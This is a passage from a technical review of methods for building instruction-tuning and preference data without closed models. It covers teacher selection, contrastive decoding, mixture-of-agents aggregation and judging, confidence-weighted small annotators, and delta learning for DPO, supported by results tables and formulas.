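Much of the team behind Magpie tested this assumption in *Stronger Models are Not Always Stronger Teachers for Instruction Tuning* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024). They had 19 open-weight models answer the same 100,000 Magpie prompts, then fine-tuned five small base models, the students, on each set of answers. Larger teachers often did worse than smaller ones from the same family. Gemma-2-9B beat Gemma-2-27B for almost every student, and Llama-3.1-70B beat the 405-billion-parameter version. Students also tended to learn better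 from teachers in their own family. Xu and colleagues attributed this to compatibility, because a small model may struggle to learn from answers to which it assigned very low probability before training.

In another experiment, with prompts from several sources, open-weight models were better teachers than GPT-4. A 4-billion-parameter student averaged 16.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with Qwen2.5-72B as its teacher, 14.9 with Gemma-2-9B and 5.7 with GPT-4. Xu and colleagues suspect that the student scored lower with GPT-4 because GPT-4 wrote shorter answers, which the benchmarks' graders tend to mark down. Length is probably not the whole explanation, since GPT-4 also came last on the AlpacaEval score that corrects for it.

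AgoraBench, a benchmark for teachers, gave a less encouraging result for open weights. Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Language Models as Synthetic Data Generators*, had each teacher answer the same 10,000 prompts and fine-tuned the base version of Llama-3.1-8B on the answers. They measured the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR} = 100\times\frac{\text{score of student}-\text{score of base model}}{\text{score of Meta's Instruct model}-\text{score of base model}}.$$

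A PGR of 0 means training did not improve the student, and 100 means the student caught up with Meta's own post-trained model. On chat prompts, GPT-4o's answers recovered 30.3% of the gap. Answers from the Llama-3.1 models recovered about 5%, whether the teacher had 8, 70 or 405 billion parameters. On code, though, Llama-3.1-70B (37.1%) did better than GPT-4o (28.5%). Across all settings, a teacher's own problem-solving scores barely predicted how much its students improved.

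These two studies conflict less than they seem to. Llama models were poor chat teachers in both, and neither study compared GPT-4o with the Gemma and Qwen models that did best among the open-weight teachers. The large drop in PiKa when Llama-3-70B-Instruct replaced GPT-4o may therefore reflect a poor choice of substitute as much as a general limit of open-weight models.

More recent work supports the idea of compatibility with a tighter control. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *When the Strongest Teacher Is Not the Best Teacher*, compared nine teachers using only mathematics problems that all nine had solved, so no teacher had an advantage from being right more often. More accurate teachers still did not reliably produce more accurate students. Hu and colleagues then designed a method that chooses among correct answers from 30 teachers according to how costly each would be for a particular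 student to learn. They estimate the cost as

$$S=(1-\lambda)\,d_A^2\,\lVert\mu_A\rVert^2+\lambda\,d_A d_Q\,(\mu_A\cdot\mu_Q).$$

Here $d_A$ is the average negative log-probability that the student assigns to the tokens of the answer, and $d_Q$ is the same for the question. The vectors $\mu_A$ and $\mu_Q$ are averages of the student's internal representations of those tokens, and $\lambda$ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The formula approximates how much the student's parameters would have to change to fit the answer. For each question, the method draws an answer at random from the group with the lowest values, and recomputes all the values after each round of training.

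With this method, a 7B Qwen student averaged 60.3 on six tasks, against 56.8 for the best alternative selection method. Selecting answers by their probability alone gave only 31.5, even though every candidate mathematics answer was correct. Such a large gap suggests that something besides compatibility, such as the format of the answers, also matters. Most of the evidence comes from mathematics. For general instructions, all ten candidate answers to each prompt came from a single teacher, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct.

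A teacher's post-training seems to matter more consistently than its size. *Ministral 3* (2026), a paper on small models from the French company Mistral, reports that teachers that had gone through preference training produced better students than teachers with SFT alone. It also reports that stronger teachers continued to improve students during post-training, though not during pretraining. However, Mistral's students copied the teacher's probabilities for every token, which contain more information than finished text. *Synthesizing Instruction-Tuning Datasets with Contrastive Decoding* (Ichinose, Ma and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar comparison using only text, with two versions of the same 7B Olmo 3 model as teachers. The student, Llama-3.1-8B, scored 32.6 on WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests, when the teacher had only gone through SFT, and 48.0 when the teacher had also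 gone through preference training and RL.

### Contrastive decoding

That comparison was a side experiment in a study of a new way to get answers out of one teacher. Ichinose and colleagues start from the finding by Gudibande and colleagues that imitation transfers behaviour better than knowledge. If that is right, the facts a teacher learned in pretraining are mostly noise in its answers, and the useful part is what post-training added. Their method, CoDIT, tries to isolate this part by comparing the teacher with its own pretrained base. For each possible next token $v$, given the prompt and the answer so far, it computes

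$$s(v)=\ln P_{\text{post}}(v)-\ln P_{\text{pre}}(v)$$

and writes the token with the highest score, considering only tokens for which $P_{\text{post}}(v)$ is at least $\alpha$ times the probability of the post-trained model's favourite.

Suppose the post-trained model gives "In" a probability of 0.5 as the first word of an answer and "Here" a probability of 0.3, while the base model gives them 0.6 and 0.05. The scores are −0.18 and 1.79, so CoDIT writes "Here", although the post-trained model would more often write "In". Without the restriction, an absurd token with probabilities of 0.001 and 0.00001 would be chosen, with a score of 4.6. If $\alpha$ is 0.06, a token needs a probability of at least 0.03 from the post-trained model, so the absurd token is excluded.

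Three open-weight teachers answered 250,333 real user prompts this way, and Ichinose and colleagues trained three students on each set of answers. In all nine pairings, the student scored higher on WildBench than one trained on the teacher's ordinary answers. With Gemma-3-27B as the teacher, Llama-3.1-8B scored 54.1, compared with 48.3 when trained on ordinary answers. It scored 49.0 when a judge picked the best of five ordinary answers for each prompt. That approach took about ten times as much compute as generating a single ordinary answer, whereas CoDIT took about three times as much.

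It is less clear how much of the improvement would remain with a different grader. GPT-4o graded these WildBench runs. When Ichinose and colleagues had GPT-5.5 grade 300 of the questions, the same Llama student rose only from 4.1 to 6.2, and two of the seven pairings they checked showed almost no gain. With so few questions, differences of this size could be chance. CoDIT also requires the weights of both versions of the teacher, which rules out closed models and open-weight models without a public base, such as Qwen 3 32B. Ichinose and colleagues did not consider whether the answers were harmful, so their study provides no evidence on the behaviour test.

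### Mixture of agents

In a mixture of agents, several teacher models, called proposers, each answer the prompt, and an aggregator reads their answers and writes a new one. *Mixture-of-Agents Enhances Large Language Model Capabilities* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced the design as a way of answering users. Its mixture of open-weight models scored 65.1% on AlpacaEval 2, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o.

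Running several large models for every request is slow and expensive, though. In *Improving Model Alignment Through Collective Intelligence of Open-Source LLMS*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) therefore used a mixture only to write training data, so that a single small model could learn to give similar answers. Their method, Mixture of Agents Alignment (MoAA), has an SFT stage, in which the mixture writes answers, and a preference stage, in which another mixture acts as a judge.

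A mixture can have any number of layers. If $x$ is the prompt and $A_{i,j}$ is model $j$ in layer $i$, the models' outputs are

$$y_{1,j}=A_{1,j}(x),\qquad y_{i,j}=A_{i,j}\Big(\bigoplus_{k=1}^{n}y_{i-1,k}+x\Big)\quad\text{for } i>1.$$

The plus sign joins two texts, and $\bigoplus$ puts the $n$ answers from the previous layer into a numbered list below instructions for merging them. MoAA uses two layers. The first contains the proposers, which are WizardLM-2-8x22B, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, Gemma-2-27B-it and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. The second contains only the aggregator, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat.

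For the earlier request, "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career", each of the four proposers writes five ideas without access to the others' answers. The software then pastes the four answers into a prompt for the aggregator. This prompt includes a warning that some of the material may be biased or incorrect, and an instruction to write a single accurate and well-organised reply that does more than copy the drafts. The aggregator might keep a suggestion about finding a mentor that appears in three of the drafts, drop one about resigning immediately, and turn the rest into concrete steps. The dataset stores only the request and the final answer, so the student is not trained on the drafts.

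Each prompt therefore takes five model calls. Wang and colleagues used about 61,000 prompts from UltraFeedback and 5,000 conversations from UltraChat, a public set of multi-turn dialogues. This comes to at least 330,000 calls, since each further turn in a conversation needs another five. The user's follow-up messages come unchanged from UltraChat, so they can refer to an answer that the mixture never gave, although Wang and colleagues saw little trouble from this in practice.

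The paper estimates that answering the UltraFeedback prompts this way costs $366, compared with $429 for GPT-4o. It calls this a saving of 23%, but these figures give 15%. The four proposers account for only about $135, and the aggregator for the rest, presumably because it has to read four answers before it writes one.

Merged answers can also refer to the drafts they came from. *Thomson* (2026), a report on the continual training of large models, describes phrases like "combining the best of both responses", which make no sense to a reader who has seen only one response. Its merging prompt therefore includes an instruction to address the task directly, without mentioning the drafts or copying their formatting. MoAA's prompt has no such instruction.

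### How well the student learned

Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which had already gone through Meta's full post-training. Its score rose from 22.3 to 43.8 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 19.5 to 40.8 on Arena-Hard. The mixture scored 62.5 and 75.9, so the student closed about half the gap to its teacher on AlpacaEval 2 and somewhat less on Arena-Hard. Gemma-2-9B, which started out stronger, gained about six points on each benchmark.

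Llama may have improved less than these numbers indicate. Other tables in the same paper list the original model's scores as 26.1 and 28.0, and the paper doesn't explain the difference. With those scores as the baseline, the gain on Arena-Hard would be 13 points instead of 21. The student also got worse at some other tasks. It solved 57.9% of the programming problems in HumanEval on the first attempt, down from 66.7%, and its scores on MATH and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell by two or three points. This may be because Wang and colleagues added no dedicated reasoning data. They also did not test whether the student still refused harmful requests.

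To find out what the mixture contributed, they kept the student and the prompts almost the same and varied the source of the answers:

| Answers used for training | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (original Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct) | 22.3 | 19.5 |
| The answers already in UltraFeedback and UltraChat | 14.5 | 11.7 |
| One of the five models' answers, chosen at random | 25.3 | 26.4 |
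| All five models' answers | 27.2 | 26.7 |
| The best of the five, chosen by a reward model | 35.6 | 38.6 |
| The aggregator's merged answer | 43.8 | 40.8 |

Training on the datasets' existing answers made the model worse, so the prompts and the extra training can't explain the improvement. Merging beat selection by a wide margin on AlpacaEval 2 but by only 2.2 points on Arena-Hard. Selection was slightly ahead on MT-Bench, a smaller benchmark of two-turn conversations.

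GPT-4o also answered the prompts as a sole teacher. Its student did better than the students trained on a random answer or on all five answers. The MoAA student beat it on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard, but not on MT-Bench. The five open-weight models therefore needed an aggregator to teach better than GPT-4o on those two benchmarks. The mixture also used five calls per prompt, while GPT-4o used one.

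### Why merging beats pooling

It may seem strange that five times as much data from the same models should help so little. The SFT loss explains it. If $p_k(y\mid x)$ is the probability that teacher $k$ gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, then training on everyone's answers minimises

$$-\frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_k}\big[\ln\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big],$$

and the minimum lies at $\pi_\theta=\frac{1}{5}\sum_k p_k$. A student that reached it would answer like WizardLM a fifth of the time, like Llama another fifth, and so on, and its answers would be as good as those of the average teacher. Choosing one answer at random leads to exactly the same target. Pooling only supplies more samples from it. Nothing in SFT tells the student that one of the answers was worse than the others.

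Selecting the best draft removes the weak ones, but the student still trains on nothing better than that draft. An aggregator can combine a good idea from one draft with a clear explanation from another, and detect when one draft contradicts the others. Scores on AlpacaEval 2 are consistent with this. The five models averaged 44.6 alone, the best of them scored 52.3, and the mixture scored 62.5.

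Another, more mundane possible explanation is that the merged answers have a more consistent style than answers from five models, because a single model, Qwen1.5-110B-Chat, wrote them all. Wang and colleagues could have checked this by having the aggregator rewrite one draft at a time, but they did not.

With newer teachers, the advantage of merging over selection looks smaller. In *Making, not Taking, the Best of N*, Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025) had five open-weight models, including DeepSeek-V3, Kimi-K2 and Qwen3-235B, answer 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts translated into nine languages. They compared two ways of using the answers: a reward model picked one, or Command A, itself one of the five teachers, merged them all. A 111-billion-parameter student initially won 22.8% of comparisons with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Training on the picked answers raised this to 43.8%, and training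 on the merged answers raised it to 46.3%. Most of the improvement therefore came from having good teachers. For a 7B student, merging helped with translation but not with open-ended chat.

### Improving the strongest model in the mixture

Llama-3.1-8B was weaker than every model in the mixture that generated its training data, so it may have improved simply by imitating better models. In a harder test, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-2-9B on the output of a small mixture of Gemma itself, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, with Gemma also serving as the aggregator. Gemma's score rose from 48.5 to 54.2 on AlpacaEval 2 and from 40.6 to 44.0 on Arena-Hard. The other two proposers had scored only 26.1 and 19.9 on AlpacaEval 2.

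No stronger model wrote any of the answers, so if the effect holds at larger scales, the best open-weight model could improve further without a closed teacher. However, it is uncertain what the two weaker models contributed. When Wang and colleagues kept the three proposers and changed the aggregator, the mixture scored 56.6 with Gemma, 30.7 with Llama and 26.8 with Mistral. Since the score depended so much on the aggregator, Gemma might have gained just as much from merging three of its own answers.

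### Do the models have to be different?

MoAA also lacks that control for the large mixture. *Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) had already tried the single-model version, called Self-MoA, for answering users directly. Qwen1.5-110B-Chat scored 65.7 on AlpacaEval 2 when it merged six answers sampled from WizardLM-2-8x22B, and 59.1 when it merged answers from six different models.

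Li and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between quality and diversity. Adding a different model makes the drafts more diverse, but a weaker one also lowers their average quality. In more than 200 experiments, the merged answers were very sensitive to draft quality, and the best results usually came from good drafts with fairly low diversity. WizardLM scored 53.1 on its own, while the weakest of the six models scored 25.4. The scores of MoAA's proposers are closer together, between 37.3 and 52.3, so mixing may have lowered quality less there.

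To show that training data benefits from several different models, someone would have to train one student on MoAA's answers and another on merged samples from the best single open-weight teacher, with five calls per prompt in both cases. A fair comparison with GPT-4o would also give it five calls per prompt. MoAA's results may also be somewhat inflated, because Wang and colleagues chose the models in the mixture partly by their scores on the three chat benchmarks they later used to evaluate the students. Those models all date from 2024. Open-weight models are now much stronger, and their drafts may leave an aggregator less to improve.

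Studies from 2026 on combining models have had mixed results, and most did not train a student model. *When Agents Disagree* (2026) reports that answers merged in the MoA style lost to a single-model baseline more than 80% of the time, and that having a judge select an answer worked better. *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) reports that a combination of three different models beat the best single model by up to 14.3 percentage points on a formal-logic benchmark, with the same number of agents. These agents voted or debated instead of merging drafts, which may explain some of the difference between the two papers' results.

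Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured 67 models on tasks with checkable answers and found that combinations rarely beat the best single model. Any system that outputs one of the models' answers can be right at most $1-\beta$ of the time, where $\beta$ is the share of questions that every model gets wrong. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, $\beta$ was 5.2%. The best single model often falls short of this limit. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the best of 15 models got 85% right, while at least one of the 15 was right 97% of the time. It is hard to know which model to trust, and systems that tried to predict this from the question gained almost nothing. When the models were about equally good, a varied group did better than repeated samples from one model.

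People who generate training data have an easier task, because they can check the answers afterwards. In mathematics or code, a program can keep whichever answer is correct, so it helps to use models that fail on different questions. An aggregator could exceed Chen's limit by writing a correct answer that none of the proposers gave. For career advice, no program can tell which answer is best, so the quality of the data depends heavily on the model that picks or merges the answers.

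## Labelling preferences without a closed judge

The UltraFeedback preference dataset used GPT-4 to judge which responses were better, and later datasets built the same way used GPT-4o. A developer can avoid a closed judge by having open-weight models compare the responses. The developer can also skip the comparison by generating the responses with two models, one of which usually writes better ones than the other.

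### A mixture of agents as judge

MoAA uses a mixture of open-weight models as the judge in its preference stage. Wang and colleagues took 6,000 UltraFeedback prompts and sampled five responses to each from the student model they had just fine-tuned. The mixture ranked the five, and the best and worst became a preference pair for DPO. Results were worse when the mixture also generated the responses, probably because those responses differed too much from what the student would generate itself.

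The judge compares two responses at a time. A model first reads the request and both responses, then picks the three most relevant of eight criteria: instruction adherence, relevance, accuracy, depth, clarity, helpfulness, safety and robustness. If the responses are lists of ideas for regaining enthusiasm for a career, it might pick helpfulness, depth and clarity. It should pick safety when the request is about building a bomb, because a judge that rewards helpfulness there would choose the wrong response.

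Three proposers (Gemma-2-27B, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen2-72B) then each write an assessment of both lists on those criteria. Qwen2-72B, which is also the aggregator, reads the three assessments, looks for errors and disagreements, and gives a verdict. Language models often favour a response because of its position in the prompt, so the software repeats the comparison with the lists in the opposite order.

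This method takes a lot of computation. Five responses form ten pairs, each pair needs two comparisons, and each comparison takes four model calls, which makes 80 calls per prompt. Choosing the criteria adds at least ten more if it happens once per pair. For 6,000 prompts, the total is about 540,000 calls, more than the mixture needed to write all the SFT answers for 66,000 prompts and conversations. A trained reward model scores each response separately, so it needs only five calls per prompt.

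RewardBench tests judges on pairs of responses where the better one is already known. The mixture picked the better response 85.6% of the time, against 84.6% for GPT-4o and 84.0% for Llama-3.1-70B, its best member. Choosing criteria for each pair accounted for 1.1 points of the mixture's score and helped most on safety. ArmoRM, a trained reward model with 8 billion parameters, scored 90.4%.

On PPE, a newer benchmark, the mixture overtook ArmoRM, scoring 66.1% to ArmoRM's 61.0%. Wang and colleagues suspect that developers have tuned their reward models to RewardBench. On PPE's set of real human choices, the mixture agreed with people 64.7% of the time, but Llama-3.1-70B alone reached 64.3%. The mixture's advantage over its members comes mostly from questions with checkable answers.

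A more direct test of a judge is the student that its labels produce. Wang and colleagues kept the student fixed and had each judge choose the pairs from five sampled responses:

| Judge | RewardBench | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | – | 43.8 | 40.8 | 8.33 |
| PairRM, an older trained ranker | 59.8 | 50.2 | 42.2 | 8.33 |
| Gemma-2-27B | 80.9 | 56.8 | 48.8 | 8.31 |
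| Qwen2-72B | 83.2 | 55.8 | 43.5 | 8.31 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 84.0 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 8.36 |
| GPT-4o | 84.6 | 55.1 | 44.1 | 8.76 |
| Mixture of agents | 85.6 | 57.2 | 48.3 | 8.58 |
| ArmoRM | 90.4 | 57.8 | 42.3 | 8.56 |

(The RewardBench score for GPT-4o is for a version three months older than the one that labelled the pairs.)

GPT-4o was a better judge than the open-weight models only on MT-Bench, where its student came first. A developer who cares about chat quality can therefore do without it at this stage. The table is weaker evidence for using the mixture, because Gemma-2-27B alone produced a student that was about as good on AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard with roughly a quarter of the calls. Gemma-2-27B also scored lowest of the mixture's three models on RewardBench, so that benchmark is a poor guide to which judge will train the best student.

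PairRM's result is the most surprising. Random guessing would score about 50 on RewardBench, so PairRM's score there suggests that many of its labels are wrong, yet training on them raised the student's AlpacaEval score by more than six points. DPO seems to tolerate many wrong labels as long as the right ones outnumber them.

### Small annotators and their confidence

If labels can be this noisy, a much smaller model might be able to supply them. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*, Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) trained annotators with 125 million and 500 million parameters as reward models, using human comparisons from 30% of a dataset. Each annotator then labelled the other 70%, and a larger student trained on those labels.

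The annotator's scores also indicate how sure it is. If it gives the chosen response a score of $r_w$ and the rejected one $r_l$, the pair's weight is

$$C = 2\,\sigma(r_w-r_l)-1.$$

A pair with equal scores has a weight of 0. The weight is 0.46 if the scores differ by one point and 0.76 if they differ by two. Afzali and colleagues multiply each pair's DPO loss by its weight, so doubtful pairs barely affect the student. They also tried keeping only the most confident pairs, but the best cut-off varied between datasets. On a set of helpfulness comparisons, a 7B Qwen student scored 58.7 when trained on only the most confident 30% of pairs and 70.8 with weighting.

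These scores are percentages of test prompts on which a separate reward model rated the student's answer higher after preference training than before. The weighted labels led to higher average scores than a full set of human labels. Across four datasets, the Qwen student averaged 70.6 when people had labelled 30% of the data and 65.1 when they had labelled all of it. For a 1.3-billion-parameter student, the averages were 68.8 and 66.4, although the full set of human labels led to a higher score on one dataset.

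A tiny model trained on human labels could improve on them even though it agreed with the human choice on only 63% to 69% of pairs it had not seen. This may be because individual people make careless or idiosyncratic choices, while a model trained on thousands of choices learns only what they have in common. The weighting would then reduce the influence of pairs where no common pattern applies.

Another result in the same paper makes this explanation less convincing. An earlier method derives labels from a small model's probabilities, and on one dataset these labels matched the human ones only 52.6% of the time. A 14B student trained on such labels still scored 81.4, against 78.8 with human labels and 80.6 with confidence weighting. If almost random labels can produce a score this high, the scores may depend on something other than label quality.

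The students' starting points could be part of the reason. Before DPO, each student was trained with SFT on the responses that its own labels marked as chosen. Worse labels may therefore produce a worse starting point, which is easier to improve on. A student trained on random labels would help to settle this, but the main comparisons do not include one. Each result also comes from a single training run, and no people rated the answers.

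The method reduces the need for human labels but does not remove it. Even 20% of HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of human comparisons, amounts to 34,000 choices. The paper also counts the labels in UltraFeedback as human, though GPT-4 produced them, so with that dataset the small annotator partly learns a closed model's preferences.

### Human labels as a standard

Agreement rates near 65% between models and people are common. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate of about 65% for GPT-4. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best judge that Wang and colleagues list, matched 67.3% of the human choices in PPE. Part of the shortfall is probably due to disagreement among people, which no judge could predict without knowing who was choosing. A judge that differs from the human choice in a third of cases therefore isn't necessarily wrong in all of them.

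For general chat quality, there is only weak evidence that human labels train better students than model labels do. People are harder to replace when the labels need to capture what a particular group wants. In the survey behind Community Alignment, preferences varied widely within every country covered, and model labels can't reflect those differences unless someone has first collected data on them.

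### Delta learning: pairs without a judge

Geng and colleagues removed the judge. They had one small model write every chosen response and an even smaller model from the same family write every rejected one. For the career question, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model each write a list of ideas, and the larger model's list counts as chosen regardless of what the two lists contain.

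ALMoST had used the same rule of thumb in 2023, but it filtered the pairs and trained a reward model on them. Geng and colleagues apply DPO to the raw pairs and make the stronger claim that the chosen response can be worse than what the student already writes. They hypothesize that the student learns from the gap in quality (the "delta") and can end up better than either response. SFT on the same chosen responses would make the student worse.

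A toy experiment shows the effect clearly. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used an average of 5.9 bold headings per answer. The researchers treated the number of headings as if it were quality and trained the model on answers with only two or three:

| Training | Chosen response | Rejected response | Headings per answer afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 5.9 |
| SFT | 3 headings | – | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 headings | – | 2.9 |
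| DPO | 3 headings | 2 headings | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 headings | 3 headings | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 headings | 3 headings | 6.1 |

SFT pulled the model down towards the examples, while DPO taught it that more headings are better, and it turned nearly every word into a heading. The DPO loss rewards only the relative margin, so it doesn't set three headings as the target. This also makes the method risky, because the trained model can learn any consistent difference between the two models, including how much they flatter users or how easily they give in to jailbreaks.

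The effect is much smaller for ordinary quality. Geng and colleagues removed from UltraFeedback every response by a model about as good as Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct or better, then trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on what was left. Its average on eight benchmarks fell from 63.9 to 56.1 after SFT on the chosen responses, but rose to 64.5 after DPO on the pairs. In another test, they used DPO to train the 8B model to prefer its own answers to the 3B model's. Its average rose to 64.3, but fell to 63.2 when they reversed the labels.

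### Matching data that GPT-4o had labelled

The main experiment used Tülu 3, an open post-training recipe for Llama 3.1 from the Allen Institute for AI. In the original recipe, a pool of models of up to 72 billion parameters answers about 271,000 prompts, and GPT-4o scores the answers for roughly $10,000. Geng and colleagues kept the prompts and the 8B student, which had already had supervised fine-tuning, and replaced the responses and labels. When a 3B model wrote the chosen responses, generation took about 6% of the original computation, and the labels cost nothing.

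| Preference data | Average of the model that wrote the chosen responses | Student's average on 11 benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | – | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 data, with GPT-4o as judge | several models | 63.0 |

The best of the cheap datasets matched the original. Data from the same Qwen pair also matched the official preference data for a second student, the SFT version of Olmo 2 7B (55.0 against 54.8). The Tülu student reached 62.4 with SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model.

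One weakness in the argument is that the student's gain on MATH, from 31.2 to 42.6, could be ordinary learning from a better teacher. Qwen 2.5 3B was no better than the student on average, but it scored 63.1 on MATH. Other gains are harder to explain that way. On AlpacaEval 2, the student rose from 12.2 to 36.1, while the same Qwen model scored 17.8. On GSM8K, Llama 3.2 3B scored 75.7, and its pairs raised the student from 76.0 to 81.5.

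Geng and colleagues read some of the Qwen pairs and found that the 3B responses were better in different ways. Sometimes only the 3B model had the right answer, and sometimes it gave more detail or worked through a problem where the 1.5B model only stated a result.

They also had GPT-4o label the same pairs. It preferred the larger model's response 80.5% of the time, so it disagreed with about a fifth of the size-based labels. Training the student on GPT-4o's labels instead made little difference, giving an average of 62.9. That student wrote longer answers, probably because GPT-4o favours length, and this lowered its score on the length-corrected AlpacaEval 2.

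The recipe avoids closed models only in the preference stage, because the student's SFT data included answers from GPT-4o as well as from people.

### How large the gap should be

To find out what makes a good preference pair, Geng and colleagues built a dataset from every pairing of the seven Qwen 2.5 models, which range from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They measured the quality gap between the two models by having GPT-4o rate 10,000 responses from each on a scale from 1 to 5. Larger gaps produced better students up to a gap of about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data followed the same trend, and its gap was also above 0.55 points, which helps to explain why much weaker responses could match it.

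The quality of the chosen response mattered up to the student's own level and very little above it. Chosen responses from the 1.5B model, which was much weaker than the student, gave smaller gains than the size of the gap would predict. But DPO with chosen responses from the 3B model beat SFT on responses from the 72B model. This may be partly because the student, which had already learned from GPT-4o's answers, had little left to gain from more SFT.

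Two of the 21 datasets made the student worse. In both, the 72B model wrote the chosen responses and a 32B or 14B model wrote the rejected ones. During training, both responses in a pair became less likely, which DPO allows. Geng and colleagues suspect that this is especially harmful when both responses are much better than the student's own, because the student learns to avoid good answers. A developer who upgrades every model in the pool may therefore get worse preference data.

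### Why a gap between weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues proved that the effect can occur in logistic regression, a far simpler kind of model. Each input $x$ is a list of $d$ random numbers, and the correct label is 1 if $\theta^*\cdot x \ge 0$ and 0 otherwise, where $\theta^*$ is a fixed vector. A model is another vector, $\theta$, that labels inputs by the same rule. Its accuracy depends only on its alignment with $\theta^*$, written $\alpha$, which is the cosine of the angle between the two:

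$$\text{accuracy}=1-\frac{\arccos\alpha}{\pi}.$$

Suppose the better teacher has an alignment of $\alpha_c=0.5$, the weaker teacher has $\alpha_r=0.3$, and the student starts at $\alpha_0=0.8$. Their accuracies are 66.7%, 59.7% and 79.5%, so the student starts out more accurate than both teachers.

Both teachers label every input. Training raises the log-probability that the student gives to the better teacher's label and lowers the log-probability of the weaker teacher's label. When the teachers agree, the two effects cancel, so the student learns only from inputs on which they disagree. On average, each step moves the student in the direction

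$$v=\frac{\theta_c}{\lVert\theta_c\rVert}-\frac{\theta_r}{\lVert\theta_r\rVert}.$$

Part of $v$ points towards the correct vector, and the length of that part is $\alpha_c-\alpha_r=0.2$. The rest of $v$ consists of the teachers' errors. The theorem guarantees an improvement, with high probability and suitable training settings, if

$$\kappa=(\alpha_c-\alpha_r)(1-\alpha_0^2)-\alpha_0\,(e_0\cdot e_v)>0.$$

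Here $e_0$ is the part of the student's vector (scaled to length 1) that is perpendicular to $\theta^*$, and $e_v$ is the corresponding part of $v$. The first term is the useful signal, which in this example is $0.2\times(1-0.64)=0.2\times0.36=0.072$. The second is noise, which is positive when the teachers' errors push the student further in the direction where it is already wrong. Since the noise is 0.8 times the overlap $e_0\cdot e_v$, the condition holds when the overlap is below 0.09.

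The overlap is usually small in high-dimensional spaces, because random directions there are nearly perpendicular. If the teachers' errors point in random directions, the condition in this example holds for about 88% of teacher pairs in 100 dimensions and for more than 99.9% in 1,000. Language models have billions of parameters, but their errors are unlikely to point in random directions.

The gain from the theorem can be small. In this example, if there is no overlap and the two teachers' errors are unrelated, stopping training at the best point raises the student's accuracy only from 79.5% to 79.6%. Much longer training would leave the student pointing along $v$, with an accuracy of about 55%, lower than either teacher's.

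The possible gain is far larger when the teachers make similar errors, because these cancel in the subtraction. If both teachers erred in exactly the same direction, the student could reach about 88%. This may be one reason to choose both teachers from the same family, as Geng and colleagues did whenever they used model size as the label. They did not test this by pairing models from different families.

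The theory also doesn't explain why the language models stopped improving once the gap between the teachers reached about 0.55 points. In the theorem, the guaranteed gain keeps growing with the gap.

### Olmo 3's preference data

The Allen Institute for AI, where several of Geng's co-authors work, used delta learning at a larger scale for Olmo 3. Qwen 3 32B wrote the chosen responses and Qwen 3 0.6B the rejected ones. For the reasoning version, Olmo 3 Think, the team built 200,000 pairs in which both models wrote out their reasoning. Few open-weight models produced visible reasoning at the time, so the team could not have assembled a varied pool of responses for a judge to rank.

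The team tested the method on a 7B model that had already gone through SFT and averaged 70.3 on ten benchmarks. More SFT on the 32B model's responses lowered the average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, the score fell from 58.8 to 52.8 with SFT and rose to 66.3 with DPO. But DPO lowered the score on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows precise instructions, from 79.7 to 75.2.

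Here the chosen responses came from a model much stronger than the student, with an average of 83.2, so it is less obvious why imitating them did harm. The team suspects that the student's earlier SFT data was better than these responses. The responses may also have suited the student poorly, since strong models are often not the best teachers for SFT.

Preference training also made the later RL stage more effective. In a single-run comparison, the model averaged 71.9 when it went straight from SFT to RL and 74.1 when DPO came in between.

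For the Instruct version, which answers without long reasoning, the team compared several sources of pairs on a 7B model:

| Preference data | Average of nine benchmarks | BIG-Bench Hard |
|---|---|---|
| None (student before DPO) | 51.9 | 47.7 |
| Preference data from Olmo 2 | 55.5 | 55.6 |
| Newer pool of models, with GPT-4.1 as judge | 55.4 | 51.2 |
| The same, with weak models always in the pool | 56.3 | 50.4 |
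| The same, with the worst response always as the rejected one | 57.4 | 53.6 |
| Qwen 3 32B over 0.6B, without a judge | 57.6 | 49.5 |
| Qwen pairs and GPT-judged pairs together | 60.4 | 66.9 |

Better generators and a better judge at first brought no improvement over the older data. The team attributes this to nearly all the models in the new pool being good, so that the chosen and rejected responses hardly differed. The judged data improved only when the team deliberately made the rejected responses worse. Using a judge therefore doesn't remove the need for a gap in quality between the chosen and rejected responses.

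The Qwen pairs, which needed no judge, did as well as the best judged pairs, and combining the two added 2.8 points to the average score. Most of that gain came from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, where the combined data scored at least 13 points higher than either source alone. Without that benchmark, the combination is only about one point better than the Qwen pairs. The closed judge may therefore help on a narrower range of tasks than the average suggests.

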